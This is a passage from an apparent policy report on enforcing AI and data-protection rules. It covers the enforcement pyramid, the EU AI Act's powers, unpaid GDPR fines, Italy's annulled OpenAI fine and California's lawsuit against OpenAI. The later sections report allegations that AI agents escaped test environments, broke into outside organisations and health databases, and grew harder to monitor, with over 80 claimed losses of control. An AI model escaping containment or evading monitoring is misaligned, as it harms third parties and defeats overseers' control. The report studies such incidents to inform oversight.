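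The harshest sanction matters even in cases that never reach it. A company accepts advice more readily if refusing could eventually lead to its closure, so Ayres and Braithwaite expected the regulators with the harshest powers to use them least. But a regulator whose only power is to close a company cannot believably threaten to do so over a missing document. It needs measures between advice and closure, so that companies always believe it would take the next step.

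Persuasion, the base of the enforcement pyramid, can work well when backed by real powers, as the British regulator's letters about cookie banners show. In its GDPR enforcement in 2024-25, however, the same regulator relied on persuasion alone.

A regulator that spends years talking to the same few companies may also come to see things their way. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations with the company, and the power to prosecute if the regulator does not. A captured regulator could then no longer let a company off quietly. Companies might capture the group too, or the group might oppose every reasonable compromise, so Ayres and Braithwaite say other groups should be able to compete for its place.

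### Why answering in kind can work

The pyramid draws on the political scientist John Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), which models enforcement as a repeated game. Each year a company either complies with the law or evades it. The regulator is either severe or lenient, where being lenient means helping the company and overlooking trivial faults. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern of Scholz's game. The company's payoff comes first in each cell.

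| | Regulator is lenient | Regulator is severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Company evades** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company that complies under a severe regulator does worst, because it pays for compliance and is still punished for technicalities. If the two sides meet only once, the company does better by evading whatever the regulator does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the regulator is lenient, and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator is severe. The regulator also does better by being severe whatever the company does. The company therefore evades, the regulator is severe, and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if the company had complied and the regulator had been lenient.

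Repetition can change this. Suppose the regulator starts leniently and then each year copies what the company did the year before, a strategy called tit for tat. Let *w* be the value the company places on next year's payoff relative to this year's. Over an indefinite number of years, the company's total payoff is

- 3 ÷ (1 − *w*) if it always complies
- 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) if it always evades
- 5 ÷ (1 − *w*²) if it evades every other year.

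Complying is at least as good for the company as both alternatives when *w* is two thirds or more. A company that earns 15% a year on its money, as in the earlier calculation of late fines, has a *w* of 1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.87. It gets about 23 from complying, 20.5 from alternating and 11.7 from always evading, so it complies, and the regulator gets 3 a year. The regulator would get 0 a year if it were always lenient, because the company would evade every year, and 1 if it were always severe.

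The result depends on the company expecting a long future. If it also faces a 25% chance each year of going bankrupt or being taken over, *w* falls to about 0.65 and tit for tat no longer keeps it honest. Some frontier developers lose billions of dollars a year, and some may believe that getting ahead now would decide who wins. These companies have less reason to care how a regulator will see them in five years.

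Slow regulators have a similar problem. If the regulator takes three years to respond to a breach instead of one, the company weighs today's gain against a response worth only 0.66 (0.87³) as much, which is again just too little. Ireland's WhatsApp inquiry took nearly that long. A regulator can respond much sooner by demanding documents or inspecting more often, so the first response should be quick even if the fine comes later.

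Constant severity fails in this table only because the company still does slightly better by evading than by complying when the regulator is severe. With a large enough expected penalty, as in Becker's formula, the company would comply under constant severity too. The case for leniency then depends on whether cooperation gives the regulator something that force cannot. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that inspectors who penalise every technical fault make companies defensive and less willing to share information. This is a serious problem for a regulator of frontier AI, which needs developers to report dangers it would not know to ask about.

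### Tests of the theory

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the theory in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), using a survey of 999 large Australian businesses, some of which had dealt with the country's competition and consumer regulator. They separated two versions of the theory that supporters often combine. In one, the regulator responds to the company's conduct in kind, as in Scholz's game. In the other, it treats the company respectfully and tries to persuade it that the law is right. They found only limited support for the theory. The survey could not settle the matter, because the same managers described both the regulator's behaviour and their own. A manager who resented an investigation might remember the regulator as harsher than it was.

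Stronger evidence for escalation comes from American air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines until it resolves the violations. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer modeled how plants decide each quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment. They estimated the costs of investment, fines and high priority status from plants' behavior between 2007 and 2013. When they simulated a system that punished violations without regard to a plant's history, while holding total fines constant, pollution damage was 164% higher than with escalation.

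Escalation works in the model because some plants can fix their equipment cheaply, and they do so after a small fine to avoid larger ones. The regulator can then keep its heavy fines for the plants that would otherwise go on polluting. The 164% comes from a simulation, so it depends on how accurately the model describes the way plants plan ahead. The study also tests rising penalties, not persuasion. A regulator could get this benefit by responding to every first offence with a small fine instead of a friendly conversation.

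In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined American industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act, a commitment somewhat like signing a code of practice. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and if regulators had not explicitly threatened them with sanctions when they made it. Facilities with a poor compliance record were much less likely to keep it. These findings support frequent checks on frontier AI developers that have signed the EU's code, and little leniency for those that have already broken promises.

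### Criticisms and replies

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that the pyramid bases enforcement too heavily on whether a company cooperates. A company's conduct may depend more on its competitors, its internal culture or its ability to understand the rules than on the regulator's latest action. The regulator may also lack the staff or legal power to take the next step. Baldwin and Black want regulators to take all of these factors into account, check whether their methods are working, and change them when they are not.

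A regulator using the pyramid can still find out why a company broke the law, as the pyramid's defenders can reply, but the reason may call for a different measure instead of a harsher one. If a developer skipped a test because a rival was about to release a similar model, warning that developer alone does little to reduce the competitive pressure. The regulator might do better to tell all the developers at once that it will block any release without the test.

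Parker's objection is political. In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), she studied how the Australian regulator enforced the law against cartels, which are agreements between competitors to fix prices. A fine large enough to deter a profitable cartel might be more than the company could pay, so the regulator also tried to convince businesses that price-fixing was morally wrong. Many disagreed. When the regulator condemned them anyway, they complained to politicians about unfair treatment, and the regulator risked losing the support it needed to enforce the law at all. A regulator in this position must either go easy on companies or provoke a backlash, which Parker calls the compliance trap.

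One response is for the legislature to make the law's moral message clearer, as Australia did in 2009 when it made serious cartel conduct a crime. AI regulators may have an advantage, because the leading developers have warned that their own models could be very dangerous. But developers may still regard a missing document as trivial, and the US president already accuses the EU of robbing American firms. An AI regulator would be safer from the trap if its first serious case concerned a breach that ordinary people could see was dangerous.

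The pyramid also relies on the assumptions that the regulator will deal with the company again and that the first breach will do little lasting harm. The first assumption holds unusually well for frontier AI because there are so few large developers, but the second often does not.

### When a first breach could be the last

Tit for tat lets the company evade once before the regulator responds. This does little harm if the evasion is a late report. But a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can keep them permanently, and a pathogen remains a danger even if the developer later cooperates. Baldwin and Black recognise that a regulator controlling a potentially catastrophic risk may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite also allow this, since they treat starting at the base as a presumption that a regulator can set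 aside.

A rough calculation shows when waiting becomes too expensive. Take the developer with $50 billion in annual sales from the earlier example, and suppose it has released a model without a required biological test. Suspending all its sales for 30 days would cost about $4.1 billion. If a disaster would kill a million people, at a loss of $13 trillion, the suspension is worth it when the chance of that disaster during the month is above

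4.1 ÷ 13,000 ≈ 0.03%

or about one in 3,200. Lost sales are an imperfect measure of what a suspension costs, because customers may value the model at more than its price, or may switch easily to another. The larger problem is that nobody can estimate a probability this small with any confidence. The law should therefore tie the suspension to something the regulator can observe, such as a missing test result, and should not require it to prove how likely a disaster is.

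A regulator can start high on the pyramid without punishing harshly. The pyramid combines restrictions and fines, but a safety regulator should decide them separately, basing restrictions on the danger and fines on the company's fault. A developer that promptly reports a frightening test result may have to suspend the model but deserve no fine. One that lies about a harmless mistake may deserve a fine even though it doesn't need to withdraw anything.

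This separation also helps keep developers willing to look for dangers and report them. If reporting a danger brought punishment, developers would have a reason to test less. They still have some reason to, because a suspension costs them money, but an honest developer knows it can end the suspension by fixing the problem.

Four kinds of duty should start above persuasion:

- **Tests that must come before release.** The regulator should suspend the release until it has the result.
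- **Protection of model weights against theft.** If the developer has a serious weakness, the regulator should order an immediate repair with a deadline in days.
- **Publication of downloadable weights.** The developer should need a completed risk assessment first, since it cannot recall the copies.
- **Honesty towards the regulator.** A deliberately false answer should lead straight to a fine, because every lower step depends on truthful answers.

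For most other duties, the regulator can start with persuasion. This covers problems such as the format of a safety framework, a late summary of training data, or a dispute about what an unclear rule means. Persuasion also remains useful before any breach, when the regulator can explain which tests it expects and the developer can still change its plans easily.

### The AI Act's ladder of powers

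Christoph says the AI Act's powers over model providers are designed to escalate in sequence. Technical compliance dialogues are a step below these powers, and the European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice". The AI Office has held these dialogues since August 2025.

The lowest formal power is in the European Commission's *Article 91*, which allows the Commission to demand documents and information. It requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

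The Commission can get much better access than METR had at OpenAI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets it ask for access to model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

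The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three corrective measures: complying with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, reducing a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. Christoph explains that if the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

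Article 93 oddly sets a stricter condition for ordering a provider to reduce a systemic risk than for withdrawal, which is much harsher. The Commission can order risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", while the only listed condition for withdrawal is that it be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal, but the article does not specify what kind. The Commission could make the threat of withdrawal more believable by publishing the circumstances in which it would use this power.

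Fines under Article 101 are usually placed at the top of the enforcement ladder, but they work better as a separate tool. The European Commission can fine a provider for a false answer without evaluating or restricting its model. A fine also depends on intention or negligence, while the grounds listed in Article 93 concern compliance and risk, so the Act already lets the Commission separate precaution from punishment. *Article 101* also requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments when it sets the amount, which rewards cooperation.

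The implementing regulation lets the Commission go straight to the upper levels in an urgent case. Before it opens proceedings, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and evidence that appears to show an infringement. This is close to the power a regulator needs against an irreversible danger.

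The shortcut requires an apparent infringement, so it may not cover a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. A developer could also challenge it in court, arguing that a power to block a model goes beyond the "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt. A similar argument succeeded against the Commission's platform fees. Putting the interim power into the AI Act itself would remove this legal doubt.

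### The first requests and what followed

On 1 September 2026 the Commission said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had told Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). These developers had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent questions about copyright to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

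Virkkunen added that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The Office thus used its formal power mainly where talks had failed or never begun, as the pyramid recommends. But a company that talks pleasantly and discloses little could stay at the base of the pyramid for a long time.

The Commission soon alluded to the sanctions at the top of the pyramid. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Ayres and Braithwaite would rather keep such a threat in the background. But the Office had held its powers for six weeks, and companies had no record from which to judge whether it would use them.

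The Commission moved OpenAI and Anthropic up a step in October, when it asked both companies for information about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This is the clearest case so far of the Office escalating because cooperation had not produced enough information. The requests came about three months after the companies disclosed the incidents, which is quick compared with a GDPR case but slow compared with how quickly developers replace their models.

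*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

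The next step may depend more on the law than on the companies' attitude. Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt this. If the Commission loses that argument, it will not be able to escalate to stronger penalties for dangers that arise before release.

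Outside groups have begun to play part of the role that Ayres and Braithwaite gave them. Uuk reports that The Future Society and two other organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, have urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. Gao notes that anyone can also complain to the AI Office. But these groups do not see the companies' answers or join the dialogues. The implementing regulation gives complainants a right to comment before the Commission closes a case only if they are downstream providers, meaning companies that build their products on the model.

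### What should trigger each step

The Act mostly sets out the Commission's powers and seldom specifies when it should use them. Published triggers would help developers know what to expect and make it harder for the Office to ignore a case. The last column of this table contains suggestions, and the time limits are only examples.

| Step | When the Act allows it | What should trigger the next step |
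|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | At any time | The developer misses an agreed date or leaves a factual question unanswered for 14 days |
| Information request (Article 91) | When the Commission needs information to assess compliance | The answers are late, incomplete or contradicted by other evidence, or a model has entered an outside system without permission |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | The evaluators find a missing safeguard or a serious risk, or the developer obstructs them |
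| Corrective measure (Article 93) | To secure basic compliance, or after an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | The deadline passes and a retest does not show that the measure worked |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | The Office widens a restriction into withdrawal if the danger continues, and lifts it after an independent retest |
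| Fine (Article 101), available alongside any step | An intentional or negligent breach, including a false answer or a refusal of access | A repeated breach brings a larger fine |

Suppose a developer tells the Office during a dialogue that it will send the results of a cyberattack test by 1 March. Nothing arrives by 15 March, so the Office sends a formal request with a two-week deadline. The developer replies that it ran the test but cannot find the records. The Office then has good reason to run the test itself. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the Office restricts it until the developer adds safeguards that pass a retest. The Office may also fine the developer, depending on why the records are missing.

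A developer that had fixed the problem in February would have heard nothing more about it. The Office should record such a case as a success but keep the history, because if the developer makes the same mistake again, the Office should not start again with the mildest response. Contract staff must leave within six years, which makes past cases harder to remember, so the Office needs to keep the history in a file that their successors will read.

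The Office also needs a rule for moving back down the ladder. If it keeps a developer under close scrutiny for years after the developer has reformed, the developer gains nothing from cooperating, like the company in Scholz's table that complies and still meets a severe regulator. The Office could return to ordinary supervision after, say, two clean evaluations. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments, if it gave misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly, so the Commission could still act after scrutiny is eased.

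California's and New York's laws have far fewer steps. Neither provides for withdrawing a dangerous model. If a developer ignores a letter from the state, the state can do little more than sue for a small penalty, so the developer has little reason to take the letter seriously.

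## Taking a case through investigation, appeal and payment

After an authority imposes a fine or files a lawsuit, it still has to win in court and collect the money. A company with good lawyers can delay this for years, and one with no property in the country may never pay.

### What Ireland has imposed and collected

*Fines*, a table last updated by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 20 April 2026, lists 35 fines totalling €4.04 billion.

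| Status | Number of fines | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018 million |
| Awaiting confirmation by a court | 2 | €0.1 million |

The DPC had collected 60% of its fines by number but only 0.5% by value. Universities, councils, banks and a courier firm generally paid. Meta paid one fine of €17 million, which is most of the amount collected, but Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp are appealing against eight others totalling €2.83 billion.

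The difference comes mainly from Irish law, under which a fine isn't payable until a court confirms it. If the company doesn't appeal, the DPC applies to the Circuit Court for confirmation and then gives the company 28 days to pay. If the company appeals, the DPC cannot collect anything until the appeal ends. *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (The Irish Times, 2026) is therefore a slightly misleading title, because nearly all of that money is not yet due.

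Foxe's *Small fraction of €3.26 billion fines levied by Data Commissioner* reported that companies had paid €19.9 million in fines by the end of October 2024. Over the next 18 months, the DPC imposed about €780 million more but collected less than €200,000.

Companies can appeal in good faith, and some of these fines raise legal questions that no court has answered. But if the companies earn 5% a year on the €4 billion under appeal, they gain about €200 million for each year of delay, ten times everything the DPC has collected. By DLA Piper's count, Ireland has imposed more than three times as much in fines as France, which ranks second in Europe, but a ranking by money collected could be very different.

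### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web to build a search engine for police forces. In May 2021, campaign groups complained about it in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK (Fortune, 2021), and several authorities fined the company.

| Authority | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
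| UK | May 2022 | £7.55 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the first decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

In 2023, Austria's authority also found Clearview's practices illegal but imposed no fine, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*. The EU fines total nearly €96 million. In October 2025, noyb said that Clearview had paid none of them.

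Clearview says it does not operate in the EU. The GDPR also covers foreign firms that monitor people in Europe, but the company has contested this in Britain. In 2023 a tribunal set aside the UK fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal considered outside the law's scope. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that the case would return to the lower tribunal and that Clearview could still seek permission to appeal. More than three years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing over whether the regulator had power over the company.

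Winning that argument would not by itself make Clearview pay. The company has no establishment in the EU, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, so European authorities have little to seize. Authorities can sometimes act against a supplier's customers instead. In 2021, Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview's service.

Others have turned to the company's managers. Feiner's *Dutch regulator slaps Clearview AI with $33 million fine* reports that when the Dutch authority announced its fine, it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint asking Austrian prosecutors to pursue the company and its executives. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains that the GDPR lets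 member states create criminal penalties, and that the managers could face prison under Austria's. The complaint is not itself a charge, and even a conviction might have little effect on managers who stayed out of Europe.

Fines are easier to collect from most large frontier developers because they have European offices and paying customers. A developer based elsewhere that published downloadable models and sold nothing in Europe could be as hard to collect from as Clearview. The AI Act requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but the representative is a contact for the regulator and is not liable for the provider's fines. A legislature could require a deposit or insurance from providers without local assets. To keep this fair, the amount should depend on the size of the business, and a provider that leaves the market owing nothing should get its deposit back.

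### How Italy lost its case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of a data breach on 20 March 2023
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before it began
- told people too little about how it used their data
- lacked a system for checking users' ages
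- not run a public information campaign that the authority had ordered in April 2023.

The decision also ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the entire decision without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

OpenAI won because Ireland became its lead authority before Italy had taken a final decision. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, and so no lead authority. Italy opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that Italy had begun the case lawfully but should then have handed it to Ireland. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection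 Board, under which a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already taken a final decision.

Italy had sent Ireland its files on the continuing breaches and argued that it could punish the completed ones. Colla replied that the opinion does not make this distinction. A court would also have to examine the merits of each breach to decide whether it was complete, before knowing whether the authority had the power to decide the case.

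Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) wrongly describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. The judge did not rule on OpenAI's arguments about training data or transparency. Even so, OpenAI goes unpunished unless a higher court restores the fine or Ireland takes up the same breaches.

A company under investigation could use this rule to change its regulator by opening an office in a more lenient country as soon as it received a list of charges. OpenAI may not have intended this, because it formed its Irish subsidiary six days before Italy's emergency ban on ChatGPT in March 2023. A better rule would fix the competent authority on the day the company receives the charges. The company would keep its full defence, and it could challenge the authority's competence once, at the start, instead of three years later.

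In the same month, a court annulled Luxembourg's fine on Amazon, also for a reason other than the company's conduct. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the authority had not assessed whether Amazon was negligent, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The EU's highest court requires that assessment. Authorities would lose fewer cases like these if a separate legal team checked every draft decision for errors that could defeat the whole case.

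### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A summary of the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) sets out the grounds under each statute and does not list SB 53 as a ground.

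The state could probably have used SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, including breaches of other statutes. One likely reason it didn't is that a violation of SB 53 would have been harder to prove. The Hugging Face break-in may have fallen below the threshold for a reportable incident, and a claim that OpenAI broke its own safety framework could have turned into another dispute about wording. The older laws let the state make the simpler argument that OpenAI misled people and endangered the public.

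The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known flaws, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure. Other alleged targets of its agents include foreign government health databases. No court has tested any of these claims.

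The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, since it could include brief escapes that did no damage. Many of these events may have fallen below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the state might never have learned of them through the reporting system.

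The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI's public response does not directly address the subpoenas. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to. It also points to its technical report, the outside investigation it commissioned and its notices to affected organisations. These are relevant to whether OpenAI has been open with the public, but they do not show whether it gave the state everything the subpoenas required.

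Bonta wants the court to:

- forbid the practices that the state considers unfair competition
- order OpenAI to end the alleged public nuisance
- make OpenAI repay money and surrender profits gained through those practices
- impose a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control and held both defendants responsible for each, the total would be

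80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than SB 53's maximum for one violation. If it counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, the total could reach billions. California's courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh, mostly by counting individual marketing communications.

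The public nuisance claim is less certain. Bonta argues that the break-ins obstructed other people's use of their property and that unsafe testing threatens anyone with a device connected to the internet. OpenAI could reply that a few intrusions harmed particular companies, not the community, or that the risk of future attacks is too speculative. California's courts have applied public nuisance law to dangerous commercial conduct, but slowly. Local governments sued lead paint makers in 2000 and didn't settle until 2019, for $305 million.

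Other states are suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Florida, which sued in June, also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. California's case instead treats the owners of the hacked systems and the general public as the victims. This matters for safety law because a failed test could harm people who have never used ChatGPT.

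Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. No ruling had appeared by early December.

### Deadlines and missing documents

California's Attorney General cannot fine a company for a poor answer to a subpoena. The office has to ask a judge to order compliance, and the company risks punishment only if it disobeys the judge. Filing a lawsuit partly solves this problem, because the state can then demand documents and question witnesses under the court's supervision. But the state must write its accusations before it has seen much of the evidence.

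The European Commission can fine an AI provider for withholding information without going to a judge, but a single fine stops putting pressure on the company once it has been paid. A daily penalty would be a useful addition. EU competition law allows one of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is about $6.8 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion.

A company may have good reasons to refuse a request for information. The request may be too broad, or cover advice from the company's lawyers or a hacked customer's secrets. Under EU competition law, a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, but it does not have to admit a breach. A fair procedure would require the company to deliver the undisputed material at once and send the rest to a judge, who could read the unredacted version in private and rule within, say, 30 days. Daily penalties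 for withholding the disputed material would start only after that ruling, unless the objection was plainly a pretext.

The authority needs deadlines too, or a company could spend years under suspicion. But if a missed deadline ended the case, every delay would help the company, so the deadline should be paused while the company is withholding evidence. If the authority is late without a good excuse, a court can order it to decide or can reduce the fine, but the company should still have to fix the danger.

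### Acting before the final decision

Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT achieved more than its fine. The authority imposed a temporary ban ten days after the data breach of March 2023. After OpenAI offered to cooperate, the authority agreed on 11 April to suspend the ban and ordered several changes in return. OpenAI restored the service in Italy that month with clearer privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The authority took another 19 months to impose the fine, which was later overturned.

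In California, the equivalent is a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the trial. Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's summary, thought the lawsuit was unlikely to move fast enough to have any effect without one. The state would have to show that it will probably win. If it shows this and the statute provides for injunctions, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company, though the company can try to prove the opposite.

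An interim order restricts a company before anyone has proved that it did wrong, so it should be narrow and short. A court could forbid OpenAI from testing hacking models on any system with a route to the internet, without stopping its other research. The order could expire after 60 days unless the state justified it again at a full hearing. If the only evidence of danger is in documents the company has refused to hand over, the judge should be able to take that refusal into account.

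### Who holds the money during an appeal

Ireland's rule is unusually generous to companies.

| Type of case | What happens to the money during an appeal |
|---|---|
| Irish data protection fine | The company keeps it |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI | The court suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provided a bank guarantee for the full €15 million |
| Fine by the European Commission | An appeal does not suspend payment unless the court agrees, though the Commission may accept a bank guarantee |
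| Penalty imposed by a Californian court | The company normally has to post a bond, usually 1.5 times the judgment, and interest accrues |

The Commission imposes fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so they should not pile up unpaid as Ireland's have. A company that provides a guarantee can still win its appeal. When the Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine, it also cancelled the company's guarantee. A legislature worried about fairness could require refunds with interest for companies that win, and let courts reduce the guarantee for a small firm that would otherwise go bankrupt before its appeal.

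Orders to change conduct need their own rule on whether they apply during an appeal. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order to do something but not an order to stop doing something. If Bonta won, a ban on testing without safeguards could apply throughout the appeal, while an order to build a better monitoring system might not take effect for years. The state's lawyers therefore have a reason to ask for prohibitions wherever they can.

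### Settlements that somebody checks

A settlement can avoid most of these delays. If a case between California and OpenAI lasted four years and OpenAI released a new model every six months, it would release eight models before the final judgment. A settlement with weaker terms could cover all eight.

A settlement would need specific, enforceable terms, not just a promise to improve. For example, OpenAI could agree to have outsiders attack its test environment before each new series of tests, and to report every escape within three days. A court-approved monitor would have access to the logs, and OpenAI would pay a fixed sum for each missed report. If the judge made the agreement a court order, the state could enforce it without starting a new lawsuit. Outside oversight may not prevent violations, though. Within four years of Facebook's 2019 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission was alleging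 that the company had violated it, despite an independent assessor.

A company may accept excessive settlement terms because it fears bad publicity, so a judge should review the terms and the company should be free to refuse them and go to trial. A settlement also leaves the public without a ruling on what the law requires, so other developers would not learn whether testing a dangerous model in a leaky environment is a public nuisance in California. The state could partly make up for this by insisting on a published statement of agreed facts, including how many times OpenAI lost control of its agents and what happened each time.

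## Letting others besides the regulator bring cases

When an authority does nothing about a breach, outsiders may be able to sue the company themselves or make the authority act. The GDPR gives them several ways to do this, but the new AI laws give them very few.

### What the GDPR lets people do

Anyone who thinks a company has misused their data can complain to a data protection authority free of charge. They can also sue the company for a court order or compensation. If the authority rejects the complaint or gives no update for three months, the complainant can take the authority to court.

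In the EU, people can complain to a regulator and sue at the same time. *Parallel, not exclusive* (Fritz and Duschnig, 2026) describes how an Austrian authority rejected a doctor's complaint about a rating website because she had already sued the site. In June 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority may not reject a complaint only because a lawsuit is still undecided. Otherwise, the doctor might lose her lawsuit on a technicality and find that it was too late to complain.

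Compensation is a weak threat when each person's loss is small. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that claimants must prove some damage beyond the breach itself. In a November 2024 case about leaked Facebook data, Germany's highest civil court accepted that losing control of one's data counts as damage and suggested about €100 per person. The leak affected roughly six million Germans. Meta would owe €600 million if all of them claimed, more than twice Ireland's €265 million fine for the same leak, but only €6 million if 1% did. Few people will hire a lawyer for €100, so the threat depends on somebody combining the claims.

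The GDPR lets non-profit groups complain and sue on behalf of people who authorise them, and some countries let these groups act without authorisation. A separate EU directive, in force since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved consumer organisations seek court orders and compensation for many consumers at once.

Competitors can sue too if national law allows it. The Court of Justice confirmed this in October 2024, after a German pharmacist sued a rival for selling medicines on Amazon without customers' explicit consent to the use of their health data.

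### How campaign groups start cross-border cases

Political scientists distinguish "police patrols", in which officials search for breaches themselves, from "fire alarms", in which officials rely on outsiders to alert them. *Enforcing European Privacy Regulations from Below* (Jang and Newman, 2022) applies the fire alarm idea to campaign groups that use the GDPR to trigger investigations across borders.

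Several of Europe's largest cases began with such groups. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed the complaints that led to Meta's €390 million fine. The French group La Quadrature du Net complained about Amazon on behalf of about 10,000 people, which led to the €746 million fine that a court later set aside. Groups like these can choose breaches that affect millions of people, whereas most complainants report their own problem. But a complaint achieves little if the authority ignores it, as noyb found with its complaint about the music service Spotify.

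| Date | Event |
|---|---|
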